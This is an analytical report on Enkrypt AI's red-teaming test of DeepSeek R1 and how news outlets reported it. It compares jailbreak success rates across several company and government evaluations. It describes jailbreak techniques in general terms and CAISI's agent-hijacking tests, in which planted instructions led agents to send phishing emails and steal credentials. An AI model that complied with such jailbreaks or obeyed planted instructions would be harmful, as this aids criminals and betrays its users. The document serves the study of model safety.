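# How the press and policy writers received Enkrypt AI's safety report on DeepSeek R1

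## What Enkrypt AI tested and reported

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and its announcement said R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. DeepSeek also offered it as a *hosted service* through its own website and programming interface, where the company can add filters and store data. Six smaller *distilled models*, trained on R1's answers, were released under the R1 name as well. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". The next day, investors sold technology stocks around the world for fear that a cheap Chinese model would undercut the American leaders. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $592.7 billion of market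 value that day, a one-day record for Wall Street, according to Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025).

On 31 January a small Boston company, Enkrypt AI, announced the results of a safety test of R1. Sahil Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi, who both hold doctorates from Yale, founded the company in 2022. Enkrypt AI (2024) reported that it had raised $2.35 million by February 2024. It sells what VentureBeat described as a control layer for generative AI, meaning software that sits between a model and its users. Its product Sentry looks for weaknesses in a customer's AI applications and then, according to VentureBeat, deploys filters to block them. The software company Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt. The test's best-known claim was that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output.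 Journalists repeated that figure, and policy writers based arguments on it.

*Red teaming* means testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and *guardrails* are the training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful answers. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts that draw a forbidden answer, so a higher rate means a less safe model. Enkrypt AI scores models this way on its public safety leaderboard. A figure such as "11 times" is one model's rate divided by the rate of another, the *comparison model*.

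### The five tests

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025) covers five kinds of bad output. To test for bias, the testers prompted R1 to link qualities, emotions, professions or objects with groups defined by religion, race, gender or health. They counted 83% of these attacks as successful and warned that a business using the model could breach American lending and housing law or the EU AI Act.

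The harmful-output test, the source of the 11-times figure, covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and crime. Enkrypt used two techniques, one of which hides the request inside a story. The other, which the company calls more advanced, puts the goal into a standard template that changes in response to the model's answers. In this test, 45% of attempts succeeded, and R1 was weakest on criminal planning, guns, illegal weapons and controlled substances.

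To measure toxicity, the testers gave R1 unfinished sentences or dialogue to complete. Only 6.68% of attacks produced toxic text, but that still put R1 in the bottom fifth of the more than 100 models on Enkrypt's leaderboard.

The name of the fourth test, "insecure code", is a little misleading, because programmers normally use the phrase for software with flaws that an attacker could exploit. Enkrypt tested whether R1 would write malware. It requested malicious programs in several ways and in a range of programming languages, and checked whether R1 would reproduce known malware signatures. Enkrypt counted 78% of these attacks as successful.

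Enkrypt AI labelled the last test CBRN, which normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The test covered only chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and the company defines the category the same way on its leaderboard. R1 produced the unwanted information in 13% of attacks.

Enkrypt compared these results with those of three American models, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The body of the report contains more comparisons than the headlines do.

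| Test | R1's attack success rate | Compared with o1 | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | similar | similar | 3 times |
| Harmful output | 45% | 11 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.5 times | 4.5 times | no ratio (Opus "almost toxicity free") |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 times | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| CBRN | 13% | 3.5 times | 2 times | 3.5 times |

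Enkrypt's summary page makes four comparisons. It puts R1's bias at 3 times that of Claude 3 Opus and its toxicity at 4 times that of GPT-4o. The other two are with o1: R1 was 4 times as prone to writing insecure code and 11 times as likely to give harmful output. Each comparison uses the model that gives the largest usable ratio. (Claude 3 Opus did even better on toxicity, but its score was too close to zero to give a meaningful ratio.) The choice of model is clearest on bias, where R1 did about as badly as both OpenAI models, but the summary compares it with Claude 3 Opus, which Enkrypt's leaderboard names as the safest model to use. However, Enkrypt rounded both "4 times" figures down from the 4.5 given in the body of the report.

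If Enkrypt had compared R1 with GPT-4o on every test, it would have reported no difference on bias. R1 would still have done worse on the other four tests, by a factor of 2.5 on harmful output, 4.5 on toxicity, 1.25 on insecure code and 2 on CBRN. The headlines would probably have been different.

### What "11 times" means

Enkrypt gives the ratios but not the other models' rates, which can be estimated by dividing R1's rate by each ratio. If R1 gave harmful output in 45% of attempts, and that was 11 times o1's rate, then o1 did so in about 4%. The same calculation gives roughly 18% for GPT-4o (a ratio of 2.5) and 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus (a ratio of 6).

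A ratio grows quickly when its denominator is small. R1's rate for insecure code was 78%, or 4.5 times o1's, which puts o1 at about 17%, a gap of 61 percentage points. The gap on harmful output was smaller, at 41 points, but the multiple was larger because o1 failed less often there than on code. Similarly, "4 times more toxic than GPT-4o" describes a difference between roughly 1.5% and 6.7% of attacks. The 11-times figure for harmful output therefore reflects how rarely o1 failed at least as much as how often R1 did.

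A company that expects a steady stream of hostile prompts would still want to know that one model will let through 11 bad answers for every one from another, but this ratio covers only one category and one rival. Enkrypt AI's overall measure, the NIST Risk Score (named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), is the plain average of the five rates. R1's average is about 45. Calculating the other three models' averages from the ratios, and assuming that "similar" bias means equal bias, gives roughly 34 for GPT-4o, 22 for o1 and 14 for Claude 3 Opus. By this measure, R1 was about twice as risky as o1.

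The leaderboard also allows a rough check on the 4%. Enkrypt AI rates o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, at 4.8 out of 5 on harmful tests, which converts to a matching 4% failure rate. But the same entry has a toxicity rating of 3, which converts to 40%, while the report's ratio implies under 3% for o1. Either the two models differed greatly in toxicity or Enkrypt ran different tests on them.

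### What the report leaves out

Enkrypt does not state how many prompts it used in any of the tests. If the 6.68% rate in the toxicity test is a simple share of attacks, that test included at least 374 attacks, since no smaller total gives a share that rounds to 6.68%. The other four rates are whole percentages, which are too coarse for a similar estimate.

Enkrypt also gives no margins of error, which matter most for the small rates that produce the large ratios. Suppose, for illustration, that o1 had failed on 4 prompts out of 100. By standard statistics, its true rate could then be between about 1.6% and 9.8%. If R1's rate stayed at 45%, the ratio could be under 5 or as high as 28. A larger test would narrow that range, but readers cannot tell whether Enkrypt ran one. The problem is common in red teaming. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* criticises the usual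 measures for giving a single score without confidence bounds, and calls the resulting findings unreliable.

Enkrypt does not specify whether a person, another language model or a list of forbidden words decided that an answer was harmful. That choice can change results considerably, and so can the way testers present the request. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two versions of one well-known safety test. In the original, testers apply 16 attack methods to each request and use one automated judge, while in a later version they make the request directly and use a different judge. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even though the tests share a name. Enkrypt's self-rewriting prompts raise a related difficulty, because an attacker allowed 20 attempts will succeed more often than one allowed two. Enkrypt does not report a limit on attempts or state that o1 faced as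 many as R1 did.

The sample answers are the only direct evidence of what Enkrypt counted as a success, and some are more convincing than others. The bias sample is fairly convincing. Enkrypt asked for profiles of two job applicants who differed only in name. R1 invented strong qualifications for the one with an English-sounding name and weak ones for the one with a Hispanic name, then recommended jobs to match. It is a single exchange, but most people would recognise the stereotype. The sample on terrorist recruitment is much weaker. R1's answer is framed as a guide to understanding and countering recruiters' tactics, and it is no more detailed than a newspaper feature. The toxicity sample is a crude thriller dialogue that continues an equally crude opening. The code sample shows an old, ordinary programming technique for an operating system that most users gave up in the 1990s, and the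 code doesn't attack anything. In the CBRN sample, R1 explains how a known chemical weapon damages the body, which is the kind of toxicology found in textbooks, and gives no instructions for making or using the substance.

The five published samples are weak evidence about the rest. The 45% may well include far worse answers, since a responsible company would be unlikely to publish its most dangerous ones, but it may also include many like the recruitment essay, which a different judge would have passed. Nobody outside Enkrypt can tell which is true without the judging rules.

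The report also doesn't state whether the testers ran R1 from its downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service. The difference matters to a buyer because the hosted service may have filters that the bare model lacks, while a business that runs the weights itself has only the guardrails it adds. The web version, Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), does disclose some gaps. Its table based on a NIST list of AI risks marks confabulation (making things up), data privacy and information integrity as "Not Tested". The same table rates R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured.

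### The press release and the products

Most people learned of these results through the press release, which is more sensational than the report. The release opens with the trillion dollars that R1 had reportedly wiped off stock markets and Andreessen's Sputnik remark, and closes with Agarwal on the "AI arms race" between the United States and China (Enkrypt AI, 2025). Neither theme appears in the report, which is about business risk throughout. The release also simplifies the comparisons, repeating the 83% bias rate and the ratio against Claude 3 Opus but omitting that GPT-4o and o1 did about as badly.

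Enkrypt also overstated some of its findings in the release. It called the essay on countering recruitment "a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organizations" and the toxicology answer "a clear biosecurity threat". It presented a bottom-fifth ranking for toxicity as one for "AI safety" in general, and the 4.5-times ratio for insecure code as a ratio for "functional hacking tools", although it describes no test of whether the programs worked. It also spelled out CBRN in full, although the test didn't cover radiological or nuclear risks. Agarwal was more measured when he said that R1 might be viable for narrow applications with robust safeguards, which matches the report.

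Enkrypt sells most of those safeguards. The report ends with a checklist that recommends safety training for the model, continuous automated red teaming, guardrails that adjust to context, monitoring, and regular risk reports for executives. Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Alignment Offering* advertises safety training, with a promised 70% cut in risk. Anaconda listed red teaming, guardrails and compliance automation when describing what it had bought in 2026. Enkrypt reposted the press release on its blog as *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), and that page now has a Q&A that names Enkrypt's platform as the best for evaluating such models and invites readers to book a demo.

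The most direct link is a second blog post, dated the same day as the press release, in which Enkrypt AI (2025) introduced a "safety aligned" R1, free to download. The company suggested pairing it with its own guardrails, which it said could detect and block 99% of attacks. The model was a distilled version, far smaller than R1. Enkrypt reported that further training on 51,000 synthetic prompts had cut the model's harmful output by 99% and its overall risk by 47%, to within one percentage point of o1's. It described this as lifting "DeepSeek R1" from 69th to 12th place on its leaderboard, though it had retrained only the small model. If the numbers are right, much of the weakness was probably easy to repair, at least in the small model, which the press release does not mention.

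Enkrypt's commercial motive is a reason to want the missing details, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong. The report can reasonably be defended as a warning to the businesses it addressed. R1 was eleven days old and very cheap, and companies were already considering it. Because the weights were open, many would run it with only their own guardrails. R1 does not do better than any of the three comparison models in any row of Enkrypt's table, so the direction of the finding does not depend on the choice of headline. The US agency NIST later announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reported security shortcomings in R1 and two other DeepSeek models. Enkrypt's practical advice was to test the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and keep logs, which a consultant with nothing to sell would probably also have told a bank or a hospital to do.

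## How news outlets reported the findings

The first stories about Enkrypt's test appeared on 31 January 2025, the day of the announcement, and trade sites were still repeating its numbers on 10 February. Most of the coverage drew on the press release rather than the report itself, so many of the gaps in the coverage came from Enkrypt, though the best-known distortion came from a journalist.

### Reprints and summaries

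Enkrypt AI published the release under two headlines. The newswire version, Enkrypt AI's *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025), ran in the Manila Times with the wire service's label, so readers could tell it was not the newspaper's own reporting. Before any journalist covered the release, Enkrypt AI's website headline already called R1 "11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content" and left the comparison model, o1, to the text underneath.

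TechEconomy, a Nigerian business site, ran Enkrypt AI's text under a staff byline, which made the company's claims look like the site's own findings. IT-Online, a South African trade site, also kept most of the wording but softened one sentence. Enkrypt had announced "serious ethical and security flaws", while IT-Online wrote that the company "says it has uncovered what could be serious" flaws.

Other outlets rewrote the release, with attribution. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* was the most careful of these. It called the results "preliminary evidence", a caveat Enkrypt had not given, and reported all five ratios from the release, naming the comparison model for each. It also noted that the reactions between mustard gas and DNA "have been studied and known for years", which makes that example somewhat less alarming.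 However, it treated "insecure code" as including code with vulnerabilities, whereas Enkrypt's test was about malware.

Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* reported that R1 was about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, which the release had left out. That finding is only in the full report, so someone at Capacity had probably opened it. But the story put the "three times more biased" comparison with Claude 3 Opus near the top and the similar scores much further down. Immediately after those scores, it described Capacity's own test, in which R1 gave pro-China answers about Taiwan. Readers could easily confuse this with the bias Enkrypt had measured, which concerned demographic stereotypes.

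BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* copied the release's lists and described some of the report's sample answers. It also said that "you don't even need to attempt to jailbreak DeepSeek" to get bad output, although Enkrypt's harmful-output test relied on jailbreaks. BGR may have based this on the printed samples, several of which look like plain questions. But Tech Monitor reported that in Wall Street Journal tests, R1 refused some direct requests, including one to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, and complied once testers used jailbreaks. BGR's warning that people who run R1 on their own machines will not automatically get any later safety fixes from DeepSeek was better supported.

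### Axios and the round-ups

Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* presented Enkrypt as one of three companies that reported problems with DeepSeek that week. It began with an exposed database found by the cloud security company Wiz, then covered jailbreaks by Palo Alto Networks, then Enkrypt's report. It first gave Enkrypt's finding that R1 was four times more likely than o1 to write "malware and other insecure code". It gave the 45% rate for harmful content further down and did not mention the 11-times figure.

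That was a sensible choice for a story about cybersecurity, but the comparison made the American models look better than they should have. Axios's headline refers to "U.S. counterparts" in the plural, and one of them, GPT-4o, did nearly as badly as R1 on this test. R1's rate was 78%, and a ratio of 1.25 puts GPT-4o's at about 62%.

Axios added a caveat, labeled "Reality check", that people can jailbreak American models too, although researchers had noted that this was getting harder with ChatGPT, Claude and others. Readers could not have learned this from Enkrypt's headline ratios. Axios also asked DeepSeek for comment and got no reply. Agarwal had supplied two statements, and Axios used the one about R1 being viable for narrow applications with safeguards but left out the one about an arms race.

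It was less precise about the 45%, which it described as a share of Enkrypt's "tests" in general, although the rate comes from the harmful-output test alone. Capacity and TechRadar made the same mistake. The mistake mattered little, because the unweighted average of all five rates is also about 45%.

Trade reporters also included Enkrypt's results in longer lists of DeepSeek's problems, and most of them said the 11-times figure was a comparison with o1. Jackson (2025), in eWeek's *DeepSeek Is Plagued With Security Issues*, gave three ratios, all relative to o1. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave two, also relative to o1. It listed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus among the models tested but omitted their results. It also reported that Enkrypt had tested R1 "using three security frameworks", which makes the method sound more standardised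 than it was. The frameworks are published lists of AI risks, and Enkrypt had only matched its findings to their categories. Asokan (2025), in GovInfoSecurity's *DeepSeek AI Models Vulnerable to Jailbreaking*, gave no ratios and quoted the report's conclusion that R1 might suit "narrowly scoped applications".

### How the 11-times figure changed

Enkrypt claimed in the release that R1 was "11x more likely to generate harmful output compared to OpenAI's O1". The gadget site Pocket-lint, in *Experts warn about the risks of using DeepSeek*, kept the comparison with o1 but described the output as "harmful content that criminals could exploit". This overstated the finding, because the test also covered hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, much of which has no particular use to criminals.

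TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* (2025), which Enkrypt AI's newsroom dates to 5 February, made the bigger change. Its headline applies a ratio measured against one model to all other chatbots. The ratio for GPT-4o was 2.5, and more than 30 models ranked below R1 on Enkrypt's own leaderboard. Agarwal told Nelson in an interview for *DeepSeek Jailbreak Reveals Its Entire System Prompt*, on the trade site Dark Reading, that "there are other models that are worse than DeepSeek" and that DeepSeek was getting the attention because it was so much in the news. He also called R1 "an engineering marvel". The press release includes neither remark.

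TechRadar went further, opening with the claim that R1 is "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". This is a claim about what criminals do, and Enkrypt had no data on that. Its figure compares how two models answered the company's own test prompts. Measuring exploitation would require studying criminals' use of each model, which depends on how many of them choose it and whether its answers help them. Criminals might ignore a model that refuses very little if a better-known one can be made to comply with some effort. They might also prefer R1 by far more than 11 to 1, because they can run it on their own computers, where nobody keeps a record.

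The mention of cybercriminals probably came from the release, in which Agarwal warned that they could exploit R1's weaknesses and Enkrypt described the malware results as "a major risk for cybercriminal exploitation". But the ratio for the malware results was 4.5, not 11. TechRadar also gave the 4.5 figure several paragraphs later, as the likelihood of R1 being "manipulated by cybercriminals to create dangerous hacking tools", so its readers saw two different multiples for what sounded like much the same crime. A writer who wanted a rough measure of R1's usefulness to hackers should have used the 4.5 ratio against o1 or the 1.25 ratio against GPT-4o.

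TechRadar made two smaller changes in the same direction. It listed "data breaches" among the things Enkrypt had tested for, but Enkrypt AI's web version of the report marks data privacy as not tested. The claim probably came from Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025), which mentions "privacy breaches" in a general description of the company's testing product. TechRadar also shortened Agarwal's statement. In the release, Agarwal begins the sentence about robust safeguards by conceding that R1 "may be viable for narrowly scoped applications", but TechRadar started the quotation at "Robust safeguards".

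The shortened quotation lets readers trace the story further. *What Exactly Makes New AI Chatbot DeepSeek More 'Dangerous' Than Others?*, published by the Christian film-review site Movieguide, credits TechRadar and has the same cut, but runs the two halves together as one continuous statement. The phrase about cybercriminals also appears in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

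### What reporters checked

None of the eleven stories in the table below gave the smaller GPT-4o ratios for harmful output or malware, and only Capacity reported the similar bias scores. None questioned Enkrypt's method, though a reporter did not need technical training to ask how many prompts the company had used or who had judged the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's story even gave the size of the dataset behind another company's test, 1,912 entries.

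| Story | Model named with the 11-times figure | Outside comment | Reported asking DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | figure not given | unnamed researchers, on jailbreaking in general | yes |
| Davies (Euronews) | o1 | head of an NGO, on Chinese technology | yes |
| Computer Weekly | o1 | none | no |
| Capacity | o1 | none | no |
| BGR | o1 | none | no |
| Nelson (Dark Reading) | o1 | security executive, on his own company's jailbreak | no |
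| Infosecurity Magazine | o1 | security researcher, on his own company's test | yes |
| Asokan (GovInfoSecurity) | figure not given | two security specialists, on risks from open models | no |
| Tech Monitor | o1 | security executive, on his own company's test | no |
| Jackson (eWeek) | o1 | none | no |
| TechRadar | "other AI models" | none | no |

Several reporters quoted outsiders, but not about Enkrypt's work. Davies's Euronews story, *'Harmful and toxic output'* (2025), includes a long comment from Ross Burley, co-founder of the Centre for Information Resilience, a British NGO. Burley argued that China's technology is "an extension of its geopolitical strategy" and could entrench authoritarian narratives in democracies. A test of whether R1 writes malware or profanity has little bearing on that argument, though it may be right. Davies also covered European investigations of how DeepSeek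 handles personal data, which concern the hosted service, not copies of R1 that companies run themselves.

Enkrypt's commercial interest got even less attention. Reporters generally called it a security firm or an "AI security and compliance platform", which only hinted at what it sold. None explained that it sold guardrails, although Axios, Capacity, Computer Weekly and TechRadar all quoted Agarwal's statement that guardrails were essential. The Manila Times reprint gave more detail than the reported stories because it kept the company's closing note about its platform for detecting and removing AI threats.

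Coverage of the terrorist recruitment sample gives some idea of how closely reporters read the report. R1's essay was framed as advice on countering recruiters, but Enkrypt's release presented it as a "persuasive" piece of recruitment. Capacity repeated the release's description as fact. Davies dropped the word "persuasive" but kept the rest. Computer Weekly put "persuasive" in quotation marks but added that the blog was for "an unspecified terrorist group", though R1 had not written it for any group. Axios came closer, describing a blog about ways terrorist organisations could recruit. BGR repeated the release's version but, later in the article, correctly described the essay as a post on recruitment tactics. No reporter mentioned the word "countering", which is in the essay's title.

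### How far the story reached

Enkrypt AI's *Press releases, News Coverage and Awards* lists 15 items with DeepSeek in the title, most of them from technology and security sites. It omits coverage by BGR and Capacity, and a few of its entries look only loosely connected with the test. Axios and Euronews are the largest general news outlets on the list. Neither Forbes nor CNBC appears to have cited the report. The list has no CNBC item, and its two Forbes items are about Enkrypt's fundraising and data security for language models.

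Consumer technology sites gave the story much of its remaining audience, and they sometimes led with examples rather than a ratio. Digital Trends' headline on the first day was *DeepSeek can create criminal plans and explain mustard gas, researchers say*. Some larger newsrooms had other material. The Wall Street Journal ran its own tests of R1, and Fortune reported on a test by Cisco on 2 February under the headline *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025).

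## How other tests of DeepSeek compare

At least six companies, including Enkrypt, published findings about DeepSeek's security between 27 January and early February 2025. All six reported serious problems, but they examined different products in different ways, and only Enkrypt and Cisco also ran their tests on rival models.

### The company tests of early 2025

KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025), dated 27 January, came first. KELA, a cyber-intelligence company, got DeepSeek's own chatbot to write malware and to give instructions for making explosives and toxins. Some of its jailbreaks were two years old, and KELA noted that one of them no longer worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o in its original wording, so DeepSeek had apparently not made some well-known fixes. But KELA published examples without a count, so readers can't tell how often R1 refused. The chatbot also produced a table of private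 details about ten OpenAI employees. KELA treated this as a privacy violation, but the example fits poorly because, as KELA conceded, the details appeared to be false.

Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, tried seven scenarios on a large distilled model. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports "high" success rates but gives no percentages or comparison model. Unit 42 said it had no reason to think the web version would behave differently, but this is an assumption rather than a result.

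*DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) reports the security company Qualys's tests of a distilled version of R1 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full R1. The smaller model failed 58% of 885 jailbreak attempts and 61% of 891 other questions.

The most quoted result came from Cisco, working with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. It succeeded with all 50 on R1, for under $50 in total. A perfect score on 50 prompts means that the true success rate is probably above 93%. Some of the prompts may not have been dangerous, because HarmBench, as SecurityWeek noted, also covers copyright violations and misinformation. Cisco also didn't publish any of R1's answers.

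Fortune (2025) reported that the cloud security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database on the open internet, with no password, that held chat histories and secret keys. This was a serious failure of the hosted service, not of the model. A business running R1 on its own machines would have had nothing in that database, and the same failure could have happened with a much safer model.

| Tester | What it tested | Number of prompts | Result | Comparison models |
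|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | DeepSeek's hosted chatbot | not given | examples only | a few contrasts with ChatGPT |
| Wiz | DeepSeek's servers | none | exposed database | none |
| Unit 42 | a large distilled model | seven scenarios, prompts not given | "high" success rates | none |
| Bachwani (Qualys) | distilled 8B model | 885 jailbreak attempts, 891 other questions | failed 58% and 61% | none |
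| Cisco | R1 | 50 | 100% attack success | five, from 26% to 96% |
| Enkrypt AI | R1 | not given | 45% on harmful output | o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |

Averaging these percentages would be a mistake, partly because they count different things. Cisco counted a prompt as a success if its program found any jailbreak that worked, while Qualys counted each attempt separately. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of working, an attacker with five tries would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. Qualys's 58% and Cisco's 100% could therefore describe models that are equally easy to jailbreak.

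The definition of failure also varies. Qualys's 61% comes from questions asked without jailbreaks in 16 categories, which include factual errors and misleading legal information as well as violence and self-harm. A small model could fail by inventing a point of law, without helping anyone do harm. Even within one company, results depend heavily on the design of the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked in a different order when tested with single messages than with longer conversations. They concluded that a single-message success rate may be too little to base a security decision on.

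In all the company tests except Wiz's, which concerned a database, R1 and its smaller related models were easy to jailbreak. These companies all sell security products, as Enkrypt does, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. But researchers who don't sell such products reached similar conclusions.

### Whether the gap with OpenAI holds up

The closest outside check on the 11-times figure is by a team at two Spanish universities. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and a pre-release version of o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on the same 1,260 unsafe prompts. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

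The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm equally and varied in style, from slang to technical language, to resemble what ordinary users might type. GPT-3.5 classified the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer labelled unsafe or uncertain. They didn't recheck the ones labelled safe, so both totals may be too low. Readers can dispute these verdicts, unlike Enkrypt's, because the researchers published the prompts and answers.

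OpenAI's filter may account for some of the tenfold gap, which weakens the gap's support for Enkrypt AI's elevenfold figure. The researchers ran R1 on their own server with no added filter, but they could reach o3-mini only through OpenAI's programming interface. A filter there blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%), apparently before the model received them, and the researchers counted every blocked prompt as safe. Of the 695 prompts that got through, o3-mini answered 15 unsafely (2.2%). If it had answered the blocked prompts unsafely at the same rate, it would have given about 27 unsafe answers in total, and R1 would have given between five and six times as many, rather than ten. The true multiple could be lower still if the filter caught the hardest prompts, or close to ten if o3-mini would have refused all the blocked prompts anyway.

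The tenfold gap is relevant to a company choosing between OpenAI's service and a downloaded R1, because only OpenAI's service comes with the filter. But it is a poor measure of how the two models themselves differ. The same problem probably affects Enkrypt's ratio, since outsiders can use o1 only through OpenAI's service.

Arrieta and colleagues had tested GPT-4o on the same prompts in an earlier study, before OpenAI's interface blocked prompts in this way. GPT-3.5 had judged 79 of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 161 of R1's before the manual check. The ratio is about 2, close to Enkrypt's 2.5 for harmful output.

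The Spanish results agree quite well with Enkrypt's. R1 did much worse than OpenAI's newest reasoning models and about half as well as GPT-4o. But the researchers tested a distilled 70B model because their hardware couldn't run anything larger, so the similarity of the ratios may be partly luck. The team had also received early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme, although that doesn't explain the result for GPT-4o.

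### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a much larger evaluation. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance rather than safety.

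When CAISI's testers applied a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models responded to 8%. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) gave similar figures for public jailbreaks, 95–100% for DeepSeek's models and 5–12% for the American ones.

CAISI also reported that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading and sending email. CAISI was testing for *agent hijacking*, in which, as NIST explains, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a message. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The figure is therefore not a government confirmation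 of Enkrypt's 11, which came from a test where the user was the attacker rather than the victim.

A model can do well on one kind of safety test and badly on another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a later Chinese open-weight model, but that it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

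The jailbreak result is closer to what Enkrypt measured, and 94% divided by 8% is also about 12. But CAISI used a later version of R1, other prompts and newer rivals that weren't in Enkrypt's comparison. The absolute gap is also about twice as large, at 86 percentage points against Enkrypt's 41. CAISI's evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were still much easier to jailbreak than the leading American ones eight months later, but it can't show that 11 was the right ratio for R1 and o1 in January.

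Hartford, who criticized the evaluation on his personal blog, objected that CAISI had tested no older American models. This is a fair point about R1, which came out months before GPT-5. An American model from 2024 might have looked much more like DeepSeek's. CAISI was more cautious than the officials who promoted its work. MeriTalk quoted CAISI's warning that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not declaring any model better overall.

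### Whether the weakness is Chinese

Cisco's chart is the best evidence that an American model of R1's period could do nearly as badly. R1 failed on 100% of the 50 prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed on 96%, which Futurism described as "almost as badly". Cisco wrote that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance". For Llama, this meant resisting two prompts, a difference from R1 that could easily be chance.

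A closed American model also did badly. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave an attack success rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist. Readers' comments under Cisco's post indicate that the figure belongs to GPT-4o. Two models did clearly better: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 36% according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, and o1-preview, at 26%. R1's rate was just under four times o1-preview's, and the ratio could not have been higher because R1's rate was already 100%.

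These scores don't closely track a model's country or whether its weights are open. They fit better with the idea that some developers had worked much harder than others on resisting jailbreaks. Hartford made a similar argument when he attributed DeepSeek's results to lower spending on safety training. However, an attack that breaks nearly every model is a poor way to rank the weakest ones, and R1 might still do worse than Llama against a less persistent attacker. Enkrypt's report can't show whether it would, because all three of its comparison models were closed American ones.

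DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Meta's Llama, including the one Qualys tested, so the failures Qualys counted came from a model that combines the work of an American and a Chinese company.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cybersecurity requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI had added no filters to it, whereas the American models had theirs switched on. So a Chinese company can train an open-weight model to refuse, at least in some areas, although CAISI warned that anyone who runs such a model can remove its refusals.

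In May 2025 Enkrypt also reported that two models from the French company Mistral were "60 times more prone" than leading American models to produce child sexual exploitation material. This counts against the suspicion that Enkrypt had singled out China. It also shows that Enkrypt likes to report large multiples. Since no failure rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 60 is possible only if the comparison models fail less than 2% of the time.

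Some of DeepSeek's other faults are clearly connected with China. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Enkrypt did not test for this. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did. Neither finding has much to do with whether R1 will help a criminal.

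### DeepSeek's own safety tests

Neither DeepSeek nor anyone else appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Enkrypt's report, in English or Chinese. The nearest thing to a reply is the safety report in a revised version of DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rates the bare model's safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The company concedes that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability can make such plans more workable.

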